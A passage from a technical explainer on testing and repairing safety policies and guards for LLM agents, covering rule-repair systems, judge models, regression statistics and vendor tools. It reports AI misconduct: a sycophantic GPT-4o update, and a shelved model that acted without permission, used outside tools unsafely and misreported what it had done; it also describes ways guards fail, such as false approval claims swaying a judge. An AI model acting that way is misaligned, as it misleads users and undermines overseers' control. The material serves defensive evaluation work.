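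VEPA allows different thresholds for permissions and refusals, although the experiments used the same ones for both. For a constraint such as "never send this", it makes sense to activate new refusals immediately and apply the gate only to permissions, because a new refusal can't break the constraint and delaying it leaves a known leak open.

### How well VEPA's rules performed

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded agent runs from the benchmarks ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench. VEPA started with no rules. In each round it decided a batch of new events, then received labels for half of them and updated its policy. The table compares it with the best rival method in each test. Both F1 scores cover only the events that VEPA's active rules decided.

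| Test | VEPA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench-Safety | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ATBench | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| All three benchmarks mixed, 10 rounds | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Mixed, labels for only 5% of events | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Mixed, 30 rounds | 0.85 | 0.81 |

By the final round, active rules decided about 80% of events on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench. VEPA also kept its lead when the researchers flipped a tenth of the labels at random, scoring 0.81 on the mixed benchmarks. AGrail, which keeps a safety checklist in natural language, scored 0.77.

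An F1 score of 0.86 means very roughly one decision in seven was wrong, although the gate had estimated an error rate of 5% or less for every active rule. Part of the gap comes from the first round, when a language model made the decisions, because that round still counts towards the final score. The rest is consistent with the warning that reusing evidence makes rules look better than they are.

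The researchers also removed one component at a time and scored the policy by itself on the mixed benchmarks, counting undecided events as errors. Removing the verifier, which rejects invalid and conflicting rules, lowered the final F1 by 0.13. Replacing the Pareto search with one that kept only the newest candidate lowered it by 0.04. Removing the evidence gate lowered it by 0.03, even though more rules were then active and could decide more events.

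All the runs were recordings, so a refusal never changed what the agent did next. The tests show how well the rules classify events, but not how a live agent would respond to a refusal.

### What holds for every event

Of the five guarantees that neural network repairs can offer, locality is the easiest for rule edits to provide. In a conflict-free policy, the decision on an event depends only on the rules that match it, so an edit can't affect an event that matches neither the old nor the new version of the edited rules. This guarantee doesn't cover events that go to VEPA's language-model fallback. The fallback takes the current rules as input, so an edit might change its decisions even on events that the edited rules don't match.

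| Claim about the repaired policy | How VEPA supports it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No two rules conflict | Exhaustive check | Every event the fields can describe |
| Events outside the edited rules keep their decisions | Follows from how rules work | Every such event that active rules decide |
| Earlier correct decisions survive | Measured, and traded against repairs | Stored cases |
| A new rule decides correctly | Estimated from labelled cases | Events that resemble those cases |
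| The policy never allows a forbidden event | Not checked | None, without a separate solver query |

All of these claims concern the record that the policy receives, so none of them covers the parser's mistakes.

Some repairs change the requirement itself. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) describes a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, for an agent whose surroundings may stop behaving as its designers assumed. When the shield detects this, a program that learns logical rules from examples repairs the specification while the agent runs. If no other repair works, it weakens the agent's goals as little as possible. Passing a check against a weakened specification does not show that the system meets the original one, so the repair must not be able to change any safety constraint that has to hold in every version.

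### One edit at a time in inventory control

VEPA can combine several edits in one patch and accepts imperfect results. In *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, Garrone (2026) proposes a narrower protocol in which leaving a failure unrepaired is a normal outcome. The controller is a finite list of rules with priorities. Explicit tests detect each kind of failure and link it to a predefined edit that adds a rule, deletes one or changes the priorities.

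For example, a shop might have one rule that reorders when stock is low and another that stops orders when cash is short. If the reorder rule has priority, the shop can run out of money. Swapping their priority might fix this without altering either rule.

The protocol then runs the repaired controller in simulations that were not used to choose the edit. These use new random seeds (the numbers that determine chance events) or copies of particular starting states. The protocol rejects the repair if the results miss preset thresholds or violate guardrails, even if the original failure has become less severe.

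Garrone tested this on a simplified simulation of a business that manages its inventory with limited money. There were three outcomes:

- Failures caused by a lack of resources could not be repaired by any single edit.
- Some edits repaired a failure partly, and the protocol rejected them for violating thresholds or guardrails.
- One edit repaired a failure in which orders fluctuated too much.

The successful repair is limited evidence because the experiment created the failure by removing a rule that smoothed the orders, so a one-edit repair was certain to exist: restoring that rule. The other outcomes are useful because they show that the protocol can leave a failure unrepaired when the available edits don't help enough. Two edits may still fix a failure that one can't. Passing on new seeds is evidence from a sample and doesn't prove that the failure can't return.

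### Replaying past episodes

Explicit rules are easier to test for regressions because a program can run a new rule over old logs and list exactly which actions it would have blocked, without calling a language model or restarting the agent. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to decide whether a repair takes effect.

One of their test environments is ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. Some of its tasks require the agent to focus on a thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the episode at once. After such failures, a language model fills in one or more of six rule templates, such as "A must happen once before B". A fixed program turns the completed templates into a guard that blocks actions.

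MetaAct then replays earlier episodes of the same kind of task through the guard, and accepts it if three conditions hold:

- It blocks at least one action in at least 30% of the failed episodes.
- It blocks at most 15% of the useful actions in successful and fairly successful episodes. A useful action is one that changed what the agent observed.
- It blocks at most 10% of the actions in the successful episodes alone.

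If the guard fails, the model gets examples of actions the guard wrongly blocked or allowed and can try again, for at most three rounds in total. It is important to show the model successful episodes as well as failures. In an early trial on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model saw only failures and wrote a guard that wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful episodes.

Replay filtered out many harmful guards. On ScienceWorld episodes that MetaAct hadn't used to decide which guards to accept, the rate of harmful blocking was 6.5% for accepted guards and 23.1% for rejected ones. For catastrophic blocking, the rates were 0.2% and 10.0%. In a separate comparison of complete systems, harmful blocking was 0% with replay and 6.9% without it. The version without replay covered more failures, 43.3% compared with 21.1%, partly because it also blocked correct actions.

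The results of another experiment were less favourable. Without a filter, 6 of 23 task types had a harmful guard. With the full filter, 3 of the remaining 16 still did. The filter removed three harmful guards, but also four harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues report that guards reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 70% to 0% on ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% on WebShop. Putting the same rules in the agent's prompt left the rates at 70% and 39%. This is strong evidence that blocking an action works better than telling the agent not to take it. It is weaker evidence that the rules are right, because the researchers used the same guards to count the violations. Any violation the guards don't recognize would be missing from both the before and after figures.

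Replay also can't show what an agent will do after a refusal, because the rest of the log records what happened when nothing blocked the action. When a guard blocked an action on WebShop, the agent complied within two retries 88.1% of the time. On ScienceWorld, it did so only 35.1% of the time, even though it had just received the exact rule.

Repairs that pass separately can also be too strict when combined. In one experiment, combining accepted guards whose scopes overlapped raised the share of blocked actions from 34.7% to 51.2%. Each new guard further restricts what the agent can do, so the agent may become unable to finish its work. The whole set therefore needs to be replayed after each addition.

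### Repairs that a person confirms

A person who knows why a decision was wrong can supply information that labels don't contain. The label "allow" on event 7 fits R5, R6 and R7 equally well, but the manager who approved the contract could explain that the approval was the reason for the label, which rules out R6. Markos, Thoma and Michael (2022) call this kind of help coaching, where a person gives the conditions under which a decision should follow instead of only marking it right or wrong. They argue that coaching makes learning more efficient for little extra effort, although what the system learns depends on the coach.

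People are less reliable at seeing how a rule interacts with all the others, as in the example of the two colleagues who each edited version 1. They can also approve a wrong condition. A reviewer's approval therefore can't replace the conflict check or the solver query.

A team can combine human review with a solver check, as in ActGov. This works best if the reviewer sees the effect of an edit as well as its text. For the email agent, a program can list every event whose decision would change. The approved-mail update changes only event 7. The external-mail update changes events 7 and 8, so the reviewer would see "confidential, external, no approval: allow" before the new policy takes effect. With eight fields, the full list may be too long to read, but the program can group the changed events by their values and put new permissions first.

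## Testing the parts that cannot be proved

A solver can prove that the email policy refuses event 8, but not that a confidential contract reaches the policy as event 8. That depends on the parser, which is a language model. Several other steps around the rules may also rely on language models. A team can only test these steps by running examples and counting the errors.

| Step | An error the solver can't detect | What a test has to measure |
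|---|---|---|
| Translating the written policy into rules | The text requires approval for this document, but the rule accepts any approval | How many written requirements the rules express correctly |
| Parsing | The parser records a confidential contract as public | How often the parser mislabels confidential messages |
| Judging events that no rule covers | The fallback model allows a leak | How often the model allows forbidden events |
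| Choosing actions | A new controller words its messages in ways that confuse the parser | How well the parser reads this controller's messages |

### Errors in translation

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) checks a translated policy in several ways. A language model turns a plain-language safety request into a Python function that expresses the policy, along with formal constraints that the function must meet. VeriGuard then asks the user about any ambiguities it finds in the request, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It generates tests and revises the function until they pass. Finally, Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function meets the constraints.

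A language model writes the constraints from the same request it uses to write the policy. If it misreads the request in the same way both times, the proof succeeds even though the policy is wrong. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is sound only if the user has checked the constraints by hand. A language model also fills in the function's arguments at run time, so VeriGuard depends on a parser that the proof doesn't cover.

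They tested VeriGuard with three models on Mind2Web-SC, a benchmark with rules about which users may do what on the web.

| Model | Correct decisions | Forbidden actions stopped | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 99.0% | 95.0% |

With two of the three models, about one forbidden action in a hundred got through. The same model writes the policy and fills in its arguments, so the table doesn't show which task caused the errors. On a second benchmark, about access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no errors with any of the three models.

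A third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, tests agents against prompt injection and similar attacks. VeriGuard reduced the success rate of these attacks to 0% with all four models tested, but so did a much simpler defence in which a language model checked whether each action complied with the policy. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. The benchmark therefore can't show how much safety the proof contributes. VeriGuard's measured advantage was that agents completed more tasks, an average of 63.3% compared with 40.2% under the simpler defence when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

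A person can also compare a translation with the original text line by line. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) did this in *POLICYGUARD* for the customer-service policy of a fictional airline. GPT 5.4 had turned the policy into a checklist for each tool that changes a booking or issues a refund certificate, and a language model had checked the result for mistakes in a second pass. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklists expressed 34 exactly and 8 partly, and omitted one, which forbids changing the cabin class once the customer has flown any part of the trip. The checklists also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four, and 5 of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy.

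Most of these mistakes would cause unnecessary refusals, which customers would soon complain about. The missing requirement is more dangerous because nobody complains when the airline grants a change it should have refused. A solver wouldn't find the omission either, unless somebody had separately written that requirement as a safety constraint. The audit needs repeating whenever the policy text changes or a different model translates it.

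### Replacing the model that reads the conversation

In the airline's policy, 29 of the 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on information the agent has to look up first. For example, the agent may book a flight only after the customer has agreed to the details. The booking call looks the same whether or not the customer agreed, so checking this requirement involves reading the conversation.

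PolicyGuard does this with a second language model, which acts as a judge. Before each call that changes something, the judge reads the conversation, the policy and the checklist, and marks each requirement as met or not met. It then allows the call, or blocks it and sends the agent feedback on what is missing. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the judge's input, the agent failed all 104 runs of tasks that required a change.

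They also replaced the judge but kept the agent, the policy and the checklist the same. The test had 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse and 26 in which it should act. A task counted as a success only if the agent handled it correctly in all four runs.

| Judge | Refusal tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 22 of 24 | 4 of 26 |
| GPT 5.4 | 24 of 24 | 5 of 26 |

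GPT 5.4 got every refusal task right, so the smaller model's two failures on those tasks are regressions, even though no rule had changed. Two tasks are too few to show that the smaller judge is worse in general, especially since the agent also varies from run to run. But a company that switched to the smaller judge to save money would need to run its own test before relying on the old result.

One judge wrongly accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference, and the airline's booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. Another judge blocked a valid change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of just "yes".

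The judge is instructed to trust only facts confirmed by tools, but the number of refusal tasks handled correctly still fell from 24 to 21 when simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request. The email agent's parser has the same problem with its approval field, so its test set should include messages that falsely claim approval.

A judge has less influence if ordinary code makes the clear-cut decisions. In the in-car assistant by Bouchekir and colleagues, 25 fixed checks examine each draft action. One rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. A language model can confirm or discard the uncertain findings but can't overrule the certain ones.

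With Claude Opus 4.8 as the controller, the assistant completed 24 of 30 hidden tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 16 all three times. The benchmark organizers' own system completed 20 and 15. The assistant did worst on ambiguous requests, completing 4 of 10 in all three attempts. Code can check that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it needed to ask. The checks compiled from the policy also do nothing when no compiled rule covers the task.

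Two details of this design matter after an update. If a check crashes, the system carries on as if the check had found nothing, so a software change that breaks a check also removes its protection. A team can test for this by giving each check a deliberately bad draft after every update and confirming that the check flags it. The system also limits the number of revisions. If a draft still fails when it reaches the limit, the controller revises it once more and releases the result without another check.

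The controller's behaviour matters more when a safeguard can't block actions. Miculicich and colleagues tested a version of VeriGuard that only reported violations to the agent and prompted it to replan. On average, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When VeriGuard also blocked the offending tool call, the rate was zero or close to it.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the email team tests a new parser on 300 confidential messages, and it labels all of them correctly. The earlier calculation for 40 scenarios without a failure works here too. With a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% in one tail, the highest error rate consistent with this result is

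p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is 3/n for n cases without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, compared with 3,700 for the two-sided interval used earlier. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the volume of mail. If the staff try to send 200 confidential documents a week to outsiders without approval, an error rate of 1% would mean about two leaks a week.

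The test also has to include enough confidential messages. If the team picks 300 messages at random and only 2% of the company's mail is confidential, the sample will contain about six confidential messages. If the parser labels all six correctly, the team can conclude only that its error rate on confidential mail is below about 39%. The overall accuracy would still look excellent, because the parser handled 294 public messages correctly.

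As with the 40 scenarios, rewording a case doesn't make it a new one. If the team writes 30 contracts and words each in ten ways, it may learn no more from the 300 cases than from 30, in which case the bound rises to about 9.5%.

### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose the old parser and the new one each mislabel 12 of the same 1,000 messages. The totals are equal, but they could hide very different changes:

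| | Same 12 messages | 8 in common | None in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parsers wrong | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the old parser wrong (repairs) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Only the new parser wrong (regressions) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Both parsers right | 988 | 984 | 976 |

A team that compares only the totals could miss up to 12 regressions, so it needs to store the result for each case, as VEPA does to find its regression set.

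The direction of an error also matters. If the old parser's 12 errors marked public brochures as confidential and the new parser's 12 errors mark contracts as public, the error count is the same, but the new parser is far more dangerous.

A paired comparison can also show whether one version is better overall. Only the cases on which the versions disagree help to answer this. Let b be the number that only the new version gets right and c the number that only the old version gets right. McNemar's test, in the form that Kang and colleagues used for their combined results, computes

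z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Across three agent models, 20 tasks succeeded only with PolicyGuard and 5 succeeded only without it. This gives z = 15/5 = 3, a difference that chance would produce about 3 times in 1,000. On the tasks that required action, the counts were 7 and 5, which is consistent with no difference. The first result may be slightly overstated because the test treats the three appearances of each of the 50 tasks, one per model, as independent.

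For the two parsers with no errors in common, b and c are both 12, so z is 0. The test gives no evidence that either parser is better overall, but the new parser gets 12 messages wrong that the old one got right. If any of those errors is a leak, the safety constraint fails.

### Repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a case may pass once by luck. If a model fails a case in 20% of runs, a single run misses the failure 80% of the time and four runs miss it 41% of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This matters most after a repair, because one pass on a case that used to fail is weak evidence that the repair worked.

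Setting a model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word, reduces this variation but doesn't necessarily remove it. Kang and colleagues used this setting, but the unprotected GPT 5.4 agent's success rate still ranged from 62% to 68% over four rounds of the same 50 tasks.

Random variation also creates false regressions. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 messages are hard enough that the parser mislabels each of them in 20% of runs, and it never mislabels the rest. A typical run then has 60 × 0.2 = 12 errors. If the team runs the *same* parser twice, it should expect

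60 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 9.6

messages to pass the first time and fail the second. The team might blame these on an update if it compared one run of the old version with one run of the new. Running the old version twice shows how many differences to expect when nothing has changed. Repeating the cases that differ then helps to separate real regressions from unstable cases, although a message that the parser mislabels a fifth of the time is a problem in its own right.

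An average over runs can hide a change in consistency. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the average success rate was 69.5% with PolicyGuard and 70% without it, but the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose from 48% without PolicyGuard to 60% with it. For a constraint that must never fail, the useful count is the number of cases that fail in at least one run.

Developers often report capability scores in the opposite way. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The score at the best setting is a reasonable measure of what a model can achieve, but if users can choose the setting, a safety test should report the score at the worst one.

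### Why a test set wears out

A clean result on 300 cases means much less if the team has tried many versions on them. A parser with a true error rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If the team tries 20 such parsers and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ ≈ 63%.

The team would probably find a parser with a perfect score, release it and claim an error rate below 1%, although none of the 20 had an error rate that low. If the team had finalized all 20 versions before testing, it could correct for this by using about 600 cases instead of 300.

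Usually the team creates each new version by changing the parser's prompt to fix the last version's failures, then runs the test again. The prompt can end up containing, in effect, the answers to the test. For example, if two of the failed contracts had "Schedule B" in the title, the team might add an instruction to treat anything with those words in the title as confidential. After enough rounds the parser passes every case, and the score no longer measures how well it handles contracts outside the test.

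Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial solution in 2015, the reusable holdout. The team keeps one set of cases for development and a hidden set that only a program can access. For each new version, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns only the development score, so the team learns almost nothing about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a certain amount, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. This lets a team reuse the hidden set many times, but the set still becomes unreliable if the scores keep differing by too much. The noise also makes the method better suited to measuring averages than to finding one rare leak.

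The simpler solution is to test on new cases. The team finishes the parser, collects messages that arrive afterwards, has somebody label them, and runs the test once. If the parser fails and the team repairs it, those messages join the development set and the next version needs a new sample.

Old test cases are still worth keeping because rerunning them shows whether a known failure has come back. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

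Results on new material can be less impressive. PolicyGuard raised the share of airline tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four runs by 12 percentage points. When Kang and colleagues tested it on retail and telecom tasks, the gain was one task out of 114 in each domain. These domains differ from the airline tasks in many ways, so the smaller gains don't prove that the airline result was overfitted. But a telecom company that deployed PolicyGuard because of the airline figures would get a smaller improvement than it expected.

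### Choosing which tests to run again

A team may not need to repeat every test after a small change. If it stores each test message with the record the parser produced and the decision the policy made, it can work out which results depend on the changed part.

| Change | What still holds | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a rule | The parser's measured error rates | The solver query, and the new policy on the stored records |
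| New parser | The solver's result | Every parser case |
| New controller | The solver's result | The parser, on messages the new controller has written, and any response constraints |
| New field | Results that don't involve the field | The solver query and every parser case, with labels for the new field |
| New translation of the written policy | The parser's measured error rates, if the fields are the same | The comparison with the text, then the solver query |

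Running a new policy on stored records is as quick as replaying old logs through a guard. Testing a new parser is slower because the parser must reread every message.

The team should compare the old and new parsers' records as well as the resulting decisions. Since version 1 of the email policy never reads the approval field, a new parser that often records approvals nobody gave would pass a test of decisions alone. Comparing the records would reveal the problem before the approved-mail update makes it dangerous.

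A team cannot reliably choose a subset of tests after changing a language model's weights or prompt, because nobody can list the inputs on which the changed model will behave differently. The team can run the most relevant tests first to catch obvious failures early, but it has to run the rest before release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

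The updated model generally scored well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, and it went through the usual safety evaluations, which focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, even though the company's written specification for its models discourages it.

A larger trial with users would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this preference also contributed to the problem during training, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

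The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Two rule edits can combine in a similar way, as when one colleague deletes R3 and another adds R6, but a solver can find that problem by checking the final policy. To find the problem in GPT-4o, someone would have had to think of testing the combined model for sycophancy.

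Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it told users about the work it had done (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Otago Daily Times).

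CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds, from the Wall Street Journal's account, that the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. In an email agent, acting without permission might mean more attempts to send unapproved messages, which the policy could still block. Inaccurate disclosure would be harder to contain if the parser relied on the controller's own account of an approval.

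The tests that blocked the release compared the new model with the old one. Jain told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, so an improvement in one version did not guarantee that the next would keep it.

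Unlike in 2025, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that went wrong and stopped the release because of the results. But the published accounts omit the names of the two evaluations and the number of cases the model failed, so outsiders can't judge how large the regression was. If OpenAI retrains the model until it passes the same two evaluations, it will need new cases to show that the model has improved on anything else.

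## How updated systems are checked and released in practice

AWS documents every stage of a rule change in Automated Reasoning checks, from a failed test to the release of a new version. The product is part of Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models. It compares a chatbot's answers with a set of formal rules, which serve as the policy that allows or refuses each answer. For example, a company might use it to stop a staff chatbot from misinforming employees about parental leave.

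### Translating and checking an answer

As in the email agent, language models parse the text and explicit rules determine the result. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that the employee is eligible. Language models translate the question into two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the answer into a claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. One rule grants leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months' service, so the claim follows from the premises.

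Let R be the rules, P the premises and C the claim. The main results correspond to the answers to two solver queries:

| Can R ∧ P ∧ C be true? | Can R ∧ P ∧ ¬C be true? | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | VALID | The answer follows from the rules |
| no | yes | INVALID | The answer contradicts the rules |
| yes | yes | SATISFIABLE | The answer is right only under further conditions |
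| no | no | IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or the rules contradict each other |

AWS recommends sending VALID answers to the user and holding back INVALID ones. For a SATISFIABLE answer, the application can add the missing conditions, ask the user for more information, or send the answer with a caveat.

This last choice determines which rule edits are dangerous. Leaving conflicts aside, deleting a rule can only turn VALID and INVALID results into SATISFIABLE ones. If the application sends only VALID answers, the deletion narrows what it sends. If it also sends SATISFIABLE answers, the deletion can expand what it sends, because answers that the deleted rule contradicted may now go out.

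### Separate tests for the rules and the translation

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes two kinds of test. Generated scenarios come first and test only the rules. Each scenario is a combination of values that the rules permit, and the product shows the most suspicious ones first. One might be a full-time employee with 3 months' service who is eligible for leave. The 12-month rule permits this because it states who qualifies but not whether anyone else does. If a reviewer rejects a scenario, they explain why, and the product proposes a change to the rules. A scenario the reviewer accepts becomes a permanent test.

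Question-and-answer tests cover the translation as well. Each test contains an answer the chatbot might give, the expected result, and usually the question that prompted the answer. For instance, the answer "Yes, you are eligible" to a full-time employee with "2 years" of service should be VALID, which requires the translation to turn 2 years into 24 months. The tests should include wrong answers too. Since November 2025, the product has also generated these tests from the company's source document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). As with VeriGuard's constraints, a person still needs to check the expected results.

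When a test fails, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends checking the translation first. If "2 years" became `tenureMonths = 2`, the rules may be fine, and the fix is to add a conversion rule to the variable's description, which the language models read. If all the values are correct, the mistake is in the rules.

Several language models translate each text, and the share that agree is used as a confidence score. If too few agree, the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. A team can lower the required share to get fewer ambiguous results, but more wrong translations will then pass. Even when all the models agree, they may have made the same mistake.

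A VALID result also covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the result may be VALID. The product lists the parts of a text that it couldn't translate, but this warning helps only if the application checks the list.

### An automatic repair that passed every test

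AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced two ways to repair a policy automatically. One changes the rules and the other mainly rewrites the descriptions of variables. The rule-repair workflow takes the current policy, up to five source documents and optional instructions. It tries a change on the saved tests, adjusts it if necessary, and shows the result to a person, who accepts or discards it.

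AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* follows one repair through these stages. A chatbot tells a part-time employee with 8 months' service that they qualify for parental leave. The expected test result is INVALID, but the actual result is VALID because a rule grants leave to everyone with at least 6 months' service. The translation is correct, so the user starts a rule repair and asks for a rule that excludes part-time employees. The workflow adds this rule and deletes the old one. All four saved tests now pass, and the user accepts the change.

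But the deleted rule also gave full-time employees their right to leave. Unless another rule does the same, the repaired policy can no longer tell whether they qualify:

| Rules | Part-time, 8 months: "You qualify" | Full-time, 8 months: "You qualify" | Full-time, 8 months: "You don't qualify" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | VALID | VALID | INVALID |
| The accepted repair | INVALID | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |
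| Old rule kept, exclusion added | IMPOSSIBLE | VALID | INVALID |
| Old rule limited to full-time employees, exclusion added | INVALID | VALID | INVALID |

The workflow may have deleted the old rule because keeping both rules creates a conflict for part-time employees, as the third row shows. The repair in the fourth row avoids this conflict without losing anything. Under the accepted repair, an application that sends SATISFIABLE answers with a caveat could tell full-time employees that they don't qualify, which the original policy would have blocked.

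A single test of whether a full-time employee has the right to take leave would have exposed the problem. AWS advises users to trust the test results over the list of changed rules, but in this example only the list shows any sign of the problem, so reviewers need to read both.

AWS also recommends comparing fidelity reports from before and after a repair. These reports score how accurately the rules reflect the source document and how much of the document they cover. AWS treats a fall in accuracy as a reason to reject the repair. A missing rule might lower the coverage score instead, so a team should compare both. AWS doesn't guarantee that a repair will work or avoid regressions, and it suggests editing the rules by hand after two or three failed attempts.

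Repairs to descriptions need the same care. In another example, the policy has two variables for length of service, and the models differ on which to use. The workflow merges them into one for months of *continuous* employment, with a description that applies it to any mention of "time at the company". The ambiguous test becomes VALID, but an employee who worked there for five years, left, and came back three months ago might now get credit for five years. Changing a description changes the parser, so the team should rerun all the question-and-answer tests even if the rules stay the same.

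Amazon advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for the product, but this is its own figure, and its posts describe it differently. The November 2025 announcement applies it to detecting correct answers from language models. The post on refinement defines it as the share of correct results given an unambiguous translation, which excludes every text the models couldn't translate clearly. That post doesn't state how many cases AWS tested. The solver's reasoning is exact, so the remaining errors presumably come from wrong translations that the models agreed on, or from mistakes in the rules.

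### Saving, releasing and restoring a version

Accepting a repair changes only a working draft. To release the repair, the user saves the draft as a numbered version that nobody can alter, then attaches that version to a guardrail, the component that the application calls to check an answer. Later edits to the draft don't affect the live chatbot. AWS's documentation is inconsistent on whether a guardrail can use the draft directly. According to the concepts page, it can, but according to *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application*, the attempt returns an error.

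Saving a version requires a hash of the policy's definition. AWS's *CreateAutomatedReasoningPolicyVersion* explains that the hash confirms nobody has changed the policy since the user retrieved it. This check could protect against the earlier problem, in which two colleagues' edits were safe separately but unsafe together. But AWS's example retrieves the hash immediately before saving, so the check would miss an edit a colleague made between the tests and the retrieval. To catch such an edit, the team should record the hash when it starts testing and submit that one.

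The user can also export the exact definition, keep it in a version control system and install it with AWS's deployment tool. AWS notes that this tool doesn't extract the rules from the source document again. Installing a version therefore can't change the rules the way recompiling a written policy with a different model can.

AWS keeps earlier versions so that users can compare them or return to one. Returning to an earlier version, called a rollback, is itself an update and can be an expansion. If the email agent's owners go back from version 2 to version 1, they lose R4, and the agent can again send public messages to outsiders without approval. The old version's check also doesn't cover the current system if the company has added a field or a mail tool since that check. Before each release, a team can run the solver query on the version it would return to, using the current fields.

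### Microsoft's ASSERT and ACS

AWS generates scenarios from the policy's own rules, so these scenarios can't reveal a part of the application that never consults the policy. Microsoft's two open-source projects start from the written requirement instead. ASSERT turns it into test conversations, runs them on the actual agent, and records every model call and tool call. Agent Control Specification (ACS) uses explicit rules or a classifier (a model that sorts requests into categories) to enforce the repair while the agent works.

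Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* tests a demonstration agent for bank support, which must verify authorization before it reads or changes any sensitive customer's data. The agent had a correct check for deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client record services that developers added later never called it. ASSERT found the gap by varying the service and the type of request.

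Microsoft then compared two repairs on the same 72 test prompts. The rate of forbidden behaviour was 8% originally, 6% with a stricter prompt, and 0% with an ACS rule that applied to every service. None of the three versions mishandled legitimate requests. If the rates are shares of all 72 prompts, the stricter prompt prevented only about two violations, and the rule's 0% result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

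The published rule depends on each service labelling a customer's risk tier, and it treats a missing label as "standard". If developers add a service that omits the label, the rule will miss sensitive customers' records, much as the old check missed loan records. It would be safer to treat a missing label as sensitive.

The second requirement concerned customers who falsely claim authority to pressure the agent. These requests look well formed, and no field distinguishes them from legitimate ones, so Microsoft used a classifier. On 120 new cases, both the classifier and a stricter prompt eliminated the forbidden behaviour. The agent mishandled legitimate requests in 47% of cases with the stricter prompt and in 27% with the classifier, the same rate as the original agent.

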